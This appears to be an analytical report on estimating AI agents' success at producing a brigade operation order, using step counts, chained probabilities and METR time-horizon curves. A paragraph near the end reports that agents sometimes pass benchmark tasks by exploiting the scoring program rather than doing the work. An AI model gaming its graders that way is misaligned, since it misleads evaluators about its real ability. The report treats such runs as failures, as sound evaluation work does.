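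*Development of Brigade Staff Tasks for the COBRAS II Brigade Staff Exercise*, an Army report on a training program, helps explain the gap. The researchers wanted to base their list of staff tasks on what brigade staffs actually do, but they lacked the time, people and expertise to study staffs at work, so experienced role-players acted as a brigade staff in three missions instead. The resulting long list of tasks for selected officers is useful for counting steps but much less useful for counting hours.

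### How METR times people, and what a staff study should copy

METR calls a timed human attempt a baseline. For the main set of longer tasks in the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues started with about 460 attempts by contractors and kept 286 successful ones. They recorded the contractors' screens and voices to prevent cheating, paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others, and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. A staff study could use the same methods. Its designers would also have to decide which software the planners may use, given how much difference the program described by Kott and colleagues made.

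Leaving out the failures is more questionable. Kwa and colleagues argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or too little expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. But leaving out failures biases the times downward, because the people who would have needed longest are the ones who drop out. The bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed, and Kwa and colleagues expect their ratings for those tasks to be too low.

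The contractors failed so often that Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for them, although they were paid for up to eight hours per task. METR puts little weight on this number because the incentives were poor. A forum essay, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, disagrees and argues that even an imperfect human success rate is a better yardstick for long tasks than a fixed 50%. A staff study could accommodate both views by publishing the success rate alongside the times.

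A staff study that dropped its failures could lose most of its data. Fallesen cites a finding that over 60% of the units in the Army's exercise program for divisions and corps produced unsatisfactory plans. That finding is more than thirty years old, but if it were close to true today, the remaining plans would come from an unusually good minority. It would be better to keep each failure as a lower limit on the time required. If a planner gives up after 60 hours, the order takes a planner of similar skill more than 60 hours, and survival analysis can combine such limits with the completed times. METR mentions this option and says it would increase the measured task lengths. Either way, graders have to settle what counts as a satisfactory order before anyone starts work, as METR does with its target scores.

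Planning times also need to be averaged the way METR averages them. If one planner finishes in 50 hours and another in 200, the arithmetic mean is 125 hours and the geometric mean, the square root of 50 times 200, is 100. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it better predicts how models will do. According to METR, arithmetic means would raise its averages by about 25%, the same gap as in this example. An arithmetic mean of 128 hours in one staff study could therefore describe the same job as a geometric mean of 102 in another, and only the geometric mean would match METR's scale.

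METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people were timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the current suite, and that the other 26 have estimated times. An estimate of 102 hours for an order therefore fits the scale better than it may seem to, although METR's estimators know the tasks well and sometimes have a test run to go by.

The main obstacle to a proper study is the time it would take. The more than 800 timed attempts behind the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total. Twenty-five planners each writing one brigade order, at about 102 hours per order, would take slightly more. A shorter study could time lone planners on the war game only, starting from the same finished course of action, and compare the results with the 6 to 32 human-hours that Kott and colleagues give for a team.

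## What counts as a step, and how many there are

The 102 hours of single-person time in the running case come from assumed inputs, and counting steps is a way to check the estimate without them. The analyst divides the brigade's order into pieces, finds out how often an agent gets a piece of that size right, and multiplies. Depending on the unit, one order has 7 steps, about 40, about 120 or more than a thousand. Any of these counts can give a sensible answer if the success rate comes from pieces of the same size, but it is a mistake to multiply a count in one unit by a success rate from another.

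### One order counted in five units

Doctrine's seven steps are the largest unit, and the only one on which all editions of the manual agree.

The U.S. Army's staff reference guide divides steps into numbered substeps, with 6 in receipt of mission, 17 in mission analysis, 8 in course of action (COA) development and 4 in COA analysis, for a total of 35. Listing the actions in the last three steps adds seven: the staff scores the options, recommends one, gets the commander's decision, sends the third warning order, writes the operation order, issues it and hands the plan over. The total is 42, an average of six per step. Dividing the last three steps differently would add or remove a few.

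The number of substeps varies by edition. The 2015 handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* lists 18 in mission analysis because it includes themes and messages for outside audiences, which the 2020 guide drops. Both lists predate the current FM 5-0, so estimates based on the current count should use that manual.

Even within one edition, the total depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. For COA development, the U.S. Army guide breaks six of the eight substeps into 28 smaller activities, such as drawing the terrain on a sketch. Six of these activities set up the situation and are done only once. The other 22 are repeated for each option, so three options take 72 activities in all. If the analyst counts these 72 activities instead of the six substeps, the total rises from 42 to 108.

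Executing the war game is another single substep that contains a lot of work. The staff plays the battle in turns, in which one side acts, the other reacts, the first side adjusts, and the leader rules on the outcome. The guide suggests that a turn should cover six to eight hours of battle for a brigade, so a 24-hour operation needs up to four turns, or 17 moves including setting the starting positions. The guide allows 30 to 45 minutes for the starting positions, the same for the first turn and 30 minutes for each later turn, or two and a half to three hours in total for one option. Three options would take at least seven and a half hours, but the brigade has 4.8 hours for analysis, comparison and approval together, so it can probably play only one option in full.

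Products are the documents and graphics that the staff makes while planning. Fourteen of the substeps in mission analysis yield one each, such as a task list or a mission statement. The study of enemy and terrain yields at least four, including a map of obstacles and a list of high-value targets. Each option needs a sketch, a written statement, a synchronization matrix, and both a map and a table of the choices the commander may face during the battle, so three options need 15 products. Three warning orders, a decision matrix, the five paragraphs of the order and an assumed ten annexes bring the total to 52. The annex count is the least certain, because the executive officer or lead planner decides which annexes each operation needs.

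A determination is one checkable judgment or fact that a product must contain. The guide specifies the contents of several products in enough detail to count the determinations in each. The table assumes three options, three evaluation criteria and three decision points per option.

| Product | Required contents | Determinations |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Who, what, when, where, why | 5 |
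| Commander's information requirements | Ten or fewer questions whose answers the commander needs | 10 |
| Evaluation criteria | Title, definition, unit of measure, benchmark and formula for each | 15 |
| Screening of the options | Whether each is feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete | 15 |
| Course of action statements | Nine elements that can differ between options | 27 |
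| Decision tables | Decision, condition, information requirement, area to watch and action | 45 |
| Total | | 117 |

This leaves out the largest table the staff fills in, the synchronization matrix. The guide's example for a brigade has about 40 rows, one for each unit or factor, and three columns for every turn. With four turns and the starting positions, a single option would have about 520 cells, though many would need no thought because the guide accepts "no change" as an entry. An analyst could therefore count either 120 or 600 steps in the same order, depending on whether the count includes the cells.

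Agent actions, meaning single model calls or tool calls, don't appear in any manual. Their number depends on the software, because an agent may write a whole annex in one call or look up every grid reference separately. If each of the 117 determinations took eight or nine calls to read the sources, draft an answer and check it, the order would take about 1,000 actions, which is only a rough indication of scale.

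The Army's graded checklists give a sixth way to count. *Mission Training Plan for Headquarters, Forward Support Battalion*, a manual for a supply and maintenance headquarters, has a training and evaluation outline for each task the unit must master. Each outline breaks its task into steps with performance measures, and evaluators mark each step "GO" or "NO GO" and add up the totals. An outline for the military decision-making process (MDMP) at brigade level would be the best list of steps to start from, because these outlines are written for evaluators who have to decide whether a staff did each step.

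### Three tests for a usable unit

A unit of work is useful for this estimate if someone can check its result, later work depends on that result, and somebody has measured how often agents succeed at tasks of that size.

Several substeps fail the first test. One of the six substeps in receipt of mission is updating the running estimates, the records each staff section keeps of its own field. Under the U.S. Army guide, this continues throughout planning and the operation, so nobody can say when an agent has finished it. A mission statement is easier to check. Evaluation criteria should also be easy to check, and the guide gives "the number of tanks attacking at the decisive point" as a good example and "the number of platoons" as a bad one, because the second doesn't specify when and where the staff should count them.

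The test of dependence excludes items whose failure would not harm the order. The guide's outline for the mission analysis briefing has 19 items, including the introduction and the agenda. An agent could garble the agenda without damaging the order. Counting ten such items as steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would cut the calculated chance of overall success by 40%.

The third test is the hardest to pass because almost nobody has measured agents on staff work. Determinations do best because grading rubrics list them, as in the test of joint mission analysis covered in a later section, so a graded trial gives a success rate per determination. Doctrinal steps pass the first two tests, but they average more than 14 hours of single-person time in the running case, and few people have timed tasks of that length in any field. Agent actions do worst because, although each one is easy to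 log, whether it was right often depends on what the agent does next.

Army evaluations could supply the missing rates for human staffs if the Army published the totals of steps marked "GO". An analyst would also need to know which attempt the totals came from, because the scoring block has columns for five attempts at the same task, and a staff on its fifth try should do better than one on its first.

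### The chaining formula

If an order has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p, the chance that all of them are right is

P = p^n

The formula is exact under three assumptions: errors are independent, every step has to be right, and nobody corrects a mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this for "a chosen decomposition" of the task. In staff work, p therefore has no meaning until someone has chosen how to divide the task into steps.

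*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that at 99% success per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. The same calculation in reverse gives the success rate each step needs for a 90% chance of getting the whole order right. The table uses rounded counts and spreads the 102 hours evenly.

| Unit | Count for one order | Average single-person time | Success needed per unit for 90% overall |
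|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal steps | 7 | 14.6 hours | 98.5% |
| Substeps | 40 | 2.6 hours | 99.74% |
| Products | 50 | 2 hours | 99.79% |
| Determinations | 120 | 51 minutes | 99.91% |
| Agent actions | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 99.99% |

The required success rate per step climbs toward 100% as the steps get smaller, but a detailed count is still usable because the average number of errors allowed per order stays about the same. That average is the number of steps multiplied by the error rate of each, and it is about 0.1 in all five rows. An agent that averages one error in every ten orders gets about 90% of orders entirely right, whatever unit the analyst used to count.

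This gives a quick way to judge someone else's estimate. An estimate of 99% accuracy per determination and 120 determinations per order implies an average of 1.2 errors per order, so the agent would produce an error-free order only about 30% of the time.

### The granularity error

Suppose an analyst believes an agent completes each of the seven doctrinal steps correctly 95% of the time. The chance of a good order is then 0.95^7, or 70%. A colleague objects that the MDMP has 42 substeps and calculates 0.95^42, or 12%, for the same agent and the same order.

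The colleague applied the success rate for a whole step to each of its six substeps. If six substeps in a row succeed 95% of the time, each must succeed 99.15% of the time, because 0.9915^6 is 0.95. Forty-two substeps at 99.15% again give 70%, so dividing the work more finely on paper doesn't make the agent worse at it.

The reverse mistake is to apply a substep success rate to the number of steps, which overstates the agent's chance of completing the order. If an agent succeeds on 99.15% of single substeps in a test, its estimated chance of completing the order is 70%. Applying 99.15% to the seven steps instead gives 94%. This mistake is harder to notice because most people expect to learn something about a big job from a small test and don't ask how small the test was.

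To avoid both, the analyst should write down how long a person would need for the tasks on which the rate was measured. A rate measured on two-hour tasks should be applied to the 40 or 50 pieces that average two to three hours each. If no rate has been measured on tasks of the right length, the analyst has to assume how success falls as tasks get longer, as the half-life model in the next section does.

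Splitting the work can improve the result if it changes how people or agents do the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task into the smallest possible subtasks, corrects errors at each one, and discards outputs whose form suggests a mistake. According to the paper, splitting a task into many calls creates many points of failure instead of one, but a single long call also becomes less likely to be right as it grows. The improvement comes from correcting errors at each subtask.

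The same arithmetic applies to the brigade. If reviewers catch half of the errors, the chance of a good order rises from 70% to 84%, whether they check each of the 42 substeps or only the seven finished steps. Finer checking therefore helps only if reviewers catch a larger share of errors in small pieces. They probably do for a force ratio or a fuel calculation. For the choice between two avenues of attack, a reviewer who sees only one small piece may catch less. Kott and colleagues found that movement, losses and supply in a war game are too entangled to treat one at a time.

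### How agents depart from the formula

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests the formula on agents that work through chains of requests to other software. It uses the same segments as separate tasks and as links in a chain, so the pass rates on separate segments can be used to predict the pass rate on a chain if errors are independent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate segments, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of them. Pooled over the models, the predicted and actual rates agreed at two segments (about 84% each) and were 33 percentage points apart at 20.

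Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if its final answer and the earlier results that later segments depend on are right, so an agent can make other mistakes without failing. Mistakes in a brigade order matter more because each battalion acts on its own part. A wrong boundary in an annex can put two units in the same place even if no later step used it. The formula is probably too pessimistic for an order, but by less than the benchmark suggests.

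Errors that cluster also raise the chance of a clean result. If an agent gets 95% of substeps right on average, but all its errors fall in one order out of 20, which it misreads from beginning to end, then 95% of its orders are perfect, compared with 12% if errors were independent. If the errors were spread as evenly as possible, there might be no perfect orders. A 95% average success rate is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0 to 95% perfect orders when each order has 42 substeps, and from 65% to 95% when it has seven steps. The narrower range is a good reason to prefer large pieces when a measured rate is available for them.

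Some evidence suggests that errors do cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs of Toolathlon, a set of tool-use tasks, in which a call that strayed from the usual solution made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray too. The comparison controlled for the model and the task, so harder tasks don't explain the increase.

The paper replaces the fixed chain with a model in which an error contaminates the work, and the contamination then either causes a failure or gets repaired. It finds that survival over a long run depends mainly on the repair rate. If each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an existing error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the plan beyond repair, 28% of orders are clean after 42 steps without repairs. That rises to 72% if reviewers find and fix an existing error 20% of the time at each step. The 3% and 5% are the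 paper's illustrative values, and nobody has measured a repair rate for staff work.

Whether every step has to be right depends on the standard the order has to meet. According to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, most trainers at the Army's combat training centers think that leaving out a whole step often degrades the mission, even when time is short. Yet staffs do leave steps out and still issue orders. A good order by the manual's standard takes all seven steps, but battalions can execute an order produced with fewer.

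### Mission analysis as a network

The formula treats planning as a chain, and mission analysis isn't one. The U.S. Army guide requires a staff to finish all 17 substeps before it develops courses of action, but not to do them in sequence. Sorting them by what each one needs gives about seven rounds:

1. The staff analyzes the division's order.
2. It studies the enemy and terrain, lists its tasks and identifies its constraints.
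3. It reviews its assets, settles facts and assumptions, begins the risk assessment and drafts the information requirements.
4. It drafts the collection plan, the updated timeline, the problem statement, the mission statement and the evaluation criteria.
5. It briefs the commander.
6. The commander issues his intent and planning guidance.
7. The staff sends the second warning order.

Other sortings are possible, since the terrain also suggests tasks that the division's order never mentioned.

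The number of rounds determines how quickly a staff or a group of agents could finish, because the work within a round can be done in parallel. All 17 substeps still have to be right. If each substep succeeds 99.15% of the time, all 17 succeed 86% of the time. Counting only the seven rounds would overstate this as 94%.

How much harm an error does depends on where it occurs in the network. A misreading of the division's order carries into every later substep, while a wrong room on the planning timeline makes a few officers late. An error in the second warning order is particularly harmful because reconnaissance units treat it as their operation order and start moving long before the brigade has finished planning. A later step can correct the plan, but by then the scouts may have gone to the wrong place.

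The network also gives the staff several chances to catch the same error. The river that an agent overlooked in an earlier example should show up in the terrain study, the tasks the terrain implies, the list of missing equipment (the guide's own example is a river crossing without bridging), the constraints (which include how many vehicles a bridge can carry in a given time), and the terrain that planners draw for their first sketch. If each of these five had an even and independent chance of revealing the river, at least one would do so 97% of the time. One agent that built all five from the same misread map would have only one chance, so it helps to have a second agent or a human planner do the terrain study independently.

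Courses of action are alternatives, so the brigade needs only one of the three to be sound. If each had a 70% chance of being sound, and their flaws were unrelated, at least one would be sound 97% of the time. But all three rest on the same mission analysis, and the commander still has to pick a sound one. The chance of ending up with a sound plan is therefore higher than if the options were counted as three required steps, but lower than if they were counted as three independent attempts.

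Staffs also repeat parts of the planning process. If the commander rejects every option, the staff has to develop new ones. If that happens one time in five, the staff develops options 1.25 times per order on average, and the eight substeps of COA development become ten. A war game can also reveal a misunderstanding that sends the staff back to the start. A division in battle never stops planning. Harrell compares the daily update briefing to a daily mission analysis and calls an order an interim product, subject to revision. A count for a fragmentary order issued during a battle should therefore include only the substeps whose answers have changed since the day before.

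### Steps that decide and steps that transcribe

Of the 42 substeps, about 13 mainly involve collecting, copying or presenting existing material, such as gathering the maps, preparing the final sketch or briefing the results. The other 29 or so require a judgment, such as which tasks are essential or where to place the main attack. Five of those judgments belong to the commander: the initial guidance, the intent, the planning guidance, the choice of options to war-game and the final approval. That leaves an agent with about 24 judgments and the 13 or so more routine substeps, so n for the agent is 37 in this count.

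Some substeps, such as issuing the second warning order, require few new decisions. The U.S. Army guide lists 13 items for this order, and nearly all of them, including the mission statement, the commander's intent and the updated timeline, are already in other products by the time the staff sends it. The guide recommends that someone start compiling the order before the mission analysis briefing is over.

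Transcription can still go wrong. The guide warns staffs against filling in the synchronization matrix before the war game, because they then have to carry any change to the course of action into every related cell, and the cells that nobody updates make the error worse. Software can easily find such mistakes by comparing two documents, but that comparison won't show that the brigade has chosen the wrong main attack.

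A success rate measured only on easy work can make an estimate too high. Suppose an agent transcribes correctly 99.9% of the time and decides correctly 97% of the time. Its chance of getting all 37 substeps right is 48%. An analyst who had tested it only on formatting orders and compiling briefings would apply 99.9% to every substep and get 96%. Both success rates are invented, but a similar gap is likely wherever the test tasks were chosen because a program could mark them.

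The dividing line also depends on the staff's habits. Writing the order looks like transcription if the war game has already settled who moves when and who supports whom. According to the guide, planners should work out any details the war game left open before they publish the order. If a staff skipped the war game, whoever wrote the annexes would have to make all of those decisions, so an agent assigned only the writing would be deciding how the battalions fight together.

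## Reading a success rate off a task-horizon curve

The chaining formula requires a success rate measured on pieces of the right length, and nobody has one for most staff work. The usual substitute is the curve METR fits to each agent's results on software tasks. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons, and analysts can recover the rest of the curve from those two points.

### METR's formula

In a note from March 2026, METR sets out the curve in this form:

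p(t) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

- p(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task of length t.
- t is the length of the task, measured as the time a skilled person needs. For a brigade order, this is the single-person time.
- h is the agent's 50% horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β is the slope. The larger it is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. σ(0) is 50%, so the curve passes through 50% where t equals h.

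METR writes "log" without a base. Its formula for the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), is only correct for natural logarithms, so that must be the base it uses. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use base 2 for the same curve, which can then be written more simply:

p(t) = σ(β × log2(h/t))

The calculations below use base 2, which is easier to work with because log2(h/t) is the number of times the task would have to double in length to reach the horizon. The base-2 slope β is 0.693 times METR's.

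### Two published points fix the curve

METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Treating the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours gives h = 16. β must then make the success rate 80% at 3.1 hours. Since σ(x) is 80% when x is 1.386, and log2(16/3.1) is 2.37, β is 1.386/2.37, or about 0.59.

With those two values, the formula gives a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task, 64% on an eight-hour task and 32% on a 40-hour task. Readers can also estimate these rates without a calculator, because the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles. The odds are even at 16 hours, 1.8 to 1 at eight hours (64%) and 3.2 to 1 at four hours (76%).

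In METR's natural-log version, the same curve has a β of 0.84. An analyst who puts 0.84 into the base-2 formula gets 97% at one hour and 25% at 40 hours. The analyst can easily catch the mistake by entering the 80% horizon, for which the formula returns 88% instead of 80%.

METR fits h and β to all of an agent's results at once and then calculates the 80% horizon from them. The two published points are therefore not separate measurements, and solving for β only reverses METR's last step. The curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as METR acknowledges.

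### The half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. He assumed that an agent fails at a constant rate for every minute the task would take a person, much as a radioactive substance decays. The chance of success then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This needs only h. For Claude Mythos Preview, the two curves compare as follows.

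| Task length | Logistic curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 96% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% | 18% |

The half-life model predicts higher success rates than the logistic curve for tasks shorter than the horizon and lower rates for longer ones. For the running case, which takes 102 hours of single-person time, the logistic curve gives a 17% success rate and the half-life model gives about 1%.

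The curves differ because the half-life model assumes a constant rate of failure, so each additional hour of task length lowers an agent's remaining chance of success by 4.2%. On the logistic curve, the reduction shrinks as tasks get longer, from 8.8% for the first hour to 3.6% for the ninth and 1.5% for the fortieth.

The half-life model has a practical advantage in that it connects hours to steps. If a task of t hours consists of n equal steps, each step succeeds with probability

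2^(−t/(nh))

If a 16-hour job is cut into 40 steps of 24 minutes, each step must succeed 98.3% of the time for the whole job to succeed 50% of the time. Conversely, an agent with a 99% success rate per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If each step is a determination that would take a person 51 minutes, those 69 steps amount to a 50% horizon of about 59 hours. A claim of 99% per determination therefore implies a horizon several times longer than 16 hours.

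Both models can convert a success rate measured at one task length into a rate at another, which solves the granularity problem when the analyst only has data from small pieces. Suppose an agent gets 90% of two-hour pieces of staff work right. To estimate its success rate on an eight-hour piece, the half-life model raises 90% to the fourth power and gives 66%. The logistic curve starts from odds of 9 to 1, divides them by 1.8 for each of the two doublings, and gives 74%. For a 40-hour job the estimates are 12% and 42%, so the result of extrapolating by a factor of 20 from a small test depends mostly on which curve the analyst chose.

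### Splitting a task changes the answer

Cutting a job into pieces and multiplying their success rates leaves the overall rate unchanged under the half-life model but lowers it on the logistic curve. A 16-hour task has a 50% chance of success. Under the half-life model, two eight-hour tasks have a 71% chance each, so both succeed 50% of the time. On the logistic curve, they have a 64% chance each, so both succeed only 41% of the time, and the figure keeps falling as the pieces get smaller.

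| How the 16 hours are divided | Logistic curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task of 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 2 tasks of 8 hours | 41% | 50% |
| 4 tasks of 4 hours | 34% | 50% |
| 16 tasks of 1 hour | 23% | 50% |
| 64 tasks of 15 minutes | 15% | 50% |

The agent and the job are the same in every row. An analyst who wants a low number can get one by dividing the job into smaller pieces, even while using the correct success rate for each length of piece. This is a different error from the mismatch of rates and counts in the previous section, and checking the length of the test tasks doesn't prevent it.

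The cause is probably that a success rate at a given length is an average over tasks that are very easy for agents and tasks that are very hard for them. In an invented example, an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and 5 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 90% of the easy 16-hour tasks and 11% of the hard ones, which averages 50%. The average is 64% on eight-hour tasks and 81% on 3.1-hour tasks. These averages almost exactly match the logistic curve, although each kind of task follows the half-life model.

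If a 16-hour task is split into two halves of the same kind, the chance that both succeed is 90% when they are easy and 11% when they are hard, so the average is still 50%. The 41% comes from multiplying the average success rates of the two halves, 64% by 64%, which treats each half as if it were drawn at random from the easy and hard kinds. That would be right for a job whose parts are unrelated in difficulty.

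A brigade order falls between these cases. An agent that misjudges ground in the terrain study will probably misjudge it in the war game too, but skill with terrain is weak evidence of whether it can calculate ammunition. The whole-job reading and the product of the pieces are therefore best treated as the two ends of a range. For two pieces the range is 41% to 50%, a difference that hardly matters, but for 16 pieces it is 23% to 50%. Fewer pieces give a narrower range, which is another reason to prefer large units.

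Retries also help less when tasks vary in difficulty. If every 16-hour task had a 50% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 75% of the time. With the invented mix of easy and hard tasks, that figure would be only 60%, because an agent that fails a hard task once will usually fail it again.

### What the evidence favors

Under the half-life model's constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times as long, and for Claude Mythos Preview it is about five times as long. Success on METR's tasks therefore falls faster at short task lengths, and more slowly at long ones, than the half-life model predicts.

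The size of this gap is less certain than it looks, since the 80% horizons come from the logistic fit. METR points out that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so they flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR replaced all the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, and the ratio between the two dropped from about ten to between four and five.

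METR also tested about a dozen alternative curves by hiding one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all agents predicted best. The ordinary logistic curve did about as well as a Weibull survival curve, which extends the half-life model by letting the failure rate change with task length. None of the curves METR tried had a strictly constant failure rate, so the comparison doesn't test Ord's model directly. A Weibull curve fitted to the two points for Claude Mythos Preview has a failure rate that declines with task length, and it gives success rates of 90% at one hour, 65% at eight hours and 27% at 40 hours. This curve almost matches the logistic curve up to 16 hours and lies between the logistic and half-life models beyond that.

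The slope from METR's suite also does well on actual work that METR didn't design. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents complete 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. From the 46%, the half-life model predicts 21% for tasks twice as long, and the logistic curve with a β of 0.59 predicts 32%. In March the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones. The half-life model predicts 5% for the longer tasks, and the logistic curve predicts 14%. However, OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over, and may give agents only the long tasks that look suitable.

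Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test whether human time predicts difficulty equally well at every length. Allowing for a nonlinear relationship, they found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range. Between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat, so an agent is about as likely to fail a three-minute task as a half-hour one. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on every measure they tried, and much of the improvement came from weaker models whose horizons fall in or near the flat range.

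The flat stretch is a reason for analysts to avoid small units. METR's curve gives Claude Mythos Preview a 95% success rate on a 30-minute task and 99.2% on a three-minute one. If the two are in fact equally hard, the three-minute rate is also about 95%, and cutting a job into ten times as many pieces does not make each piece more reliable. Multiplying the success rates of the pieces would then give a result near zero for any job of a few hours, mostly because of the method rather than the agent's ability.

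They also found direct evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent's repeated runs at a task each succeeded independently at the curve's success rate, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. This fits METR's description of GPT-5, which always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, and it supports the explanation of the splitting problem given above.

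The logistic curve is better for reading the success rate of a single task, and no published work favors the half-life model's constant failure rate on METR's averages. The half-life model is still useful for converting between step counts and hours, where a slightly wrong answer is better than one that changes with the number of steps. An analyst who uses both should at least say which one produced each number. For tasks longer than the 50% horizon, it is safer to report the two results as a range.

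### How firm the published horizons are

METR has published or calculated several 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, all based on the model's attempts at the same suite of tasks. Akimov (2026) recorded the original figure in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, and the others come from METR's March 2026 note.

| How METR treated the data | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published in February 2026 | 14 h 30 min |
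| After the March 2026 correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected, with both adjustments | 5 h 20 min |

The March correction removed a mistaken penalty on steep slopes from METR's fitting procedure. The penalty had flattened every curve, which made the strongest models look better on long tasks and lengthened their 50% horizons. METR added Claude Mythos Preview two months later, so the example values don't contain this error. An analyst who finds a horizon for an early 2026 model should still check whether the estimate dates from before or after 3 March.

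The other rows are alternative analyses that METR hasn't adopted. About 15% of the tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few long machine-learning problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR suspects that the drop to 7 h 11 min mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result. *How to game the METR plot* similarly observes that, with 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, one or two more successes lengthen a horizon significantly.

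The adjustment for human times is based on METR's estimate that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are therefore probably shorter than their ratings, which inflates the measured horizons of the best agents. METR is very uncertain about the size of this effect and can't rule out a reduction in those horizons of anywhere from zero to 60%.

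For the brigade, these differences matter about as much as the choice of curve. On an eight-hour task, the corrected fit gives Opus 4.6 a 56% chance of success, and the fit with both adjustments gives it 42%.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

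Some of these errors cancel in a conversion, because the formula depends only on the ratio of t to h. If counting failed attempts would add 40% to both METR's task times and the staff's time to produce the order, the success rate is the same whether or not they are counted. The conversion goes wrong only when the two times are measured under different conventions, for instance when the planning time includes failed attempts and the horizon leaves them out.

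Random variation in which tasks the suite contains adds a margin of error of about a factor of two in each direction, and the margin can be wider for the strongest models. METR once estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 h 49 min, with a 95% interval from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models.

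METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to the example, where "at least 16 hours" might mean 16 or 32. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3.1, the chance of success would fall from 91% to 89% on a one-hour task, but rise from 64% to 69% on an eight-hour task and from 32% to 47% on a 40-hour task. The readings are therefore usable for pieces of work that take a few hours, but not for whole orders.

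Cheating is another source of error. Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, so METR has people review and rescore suspicious runs. In June 2026 METR gave three task-horizon values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored such runs. The value that counts cheating as failure is the right one for staff planning, because no staff reviewing a brigade order would count a cheated success.

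METR has since extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimates made now should start from the newest plot. The steps for finding β and reading off a success rate are the same, but the old slope may not carry over. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between time and difficulty that holds up to 30 hours to hold for longer tasks, and the curve could be unusually flat or steep beyond that point.

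These uncertainties are small compared with the effect of changing the kind of work. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizon estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI's agents reach on the company's own research tasks.

### Why the curve can't supply a 99% horizon

For Claude Mythos Preview, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, and the half-life model gives about 14 minutes. Both figures are calculated rather than measured, and Kwa and colleagues say their data can't support confident horizons even at a 95% success rate.

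METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the current suite has in total. Without that diversity, the suite might lack the type of task that the agent would fail in use. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

An order needs success rates in this region, up to 99.91% on each determination in the previous section's table. METR's curve can suggest how an agent will do on work lasting a few hours, but it can't show whether the agent gets a force ratio right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

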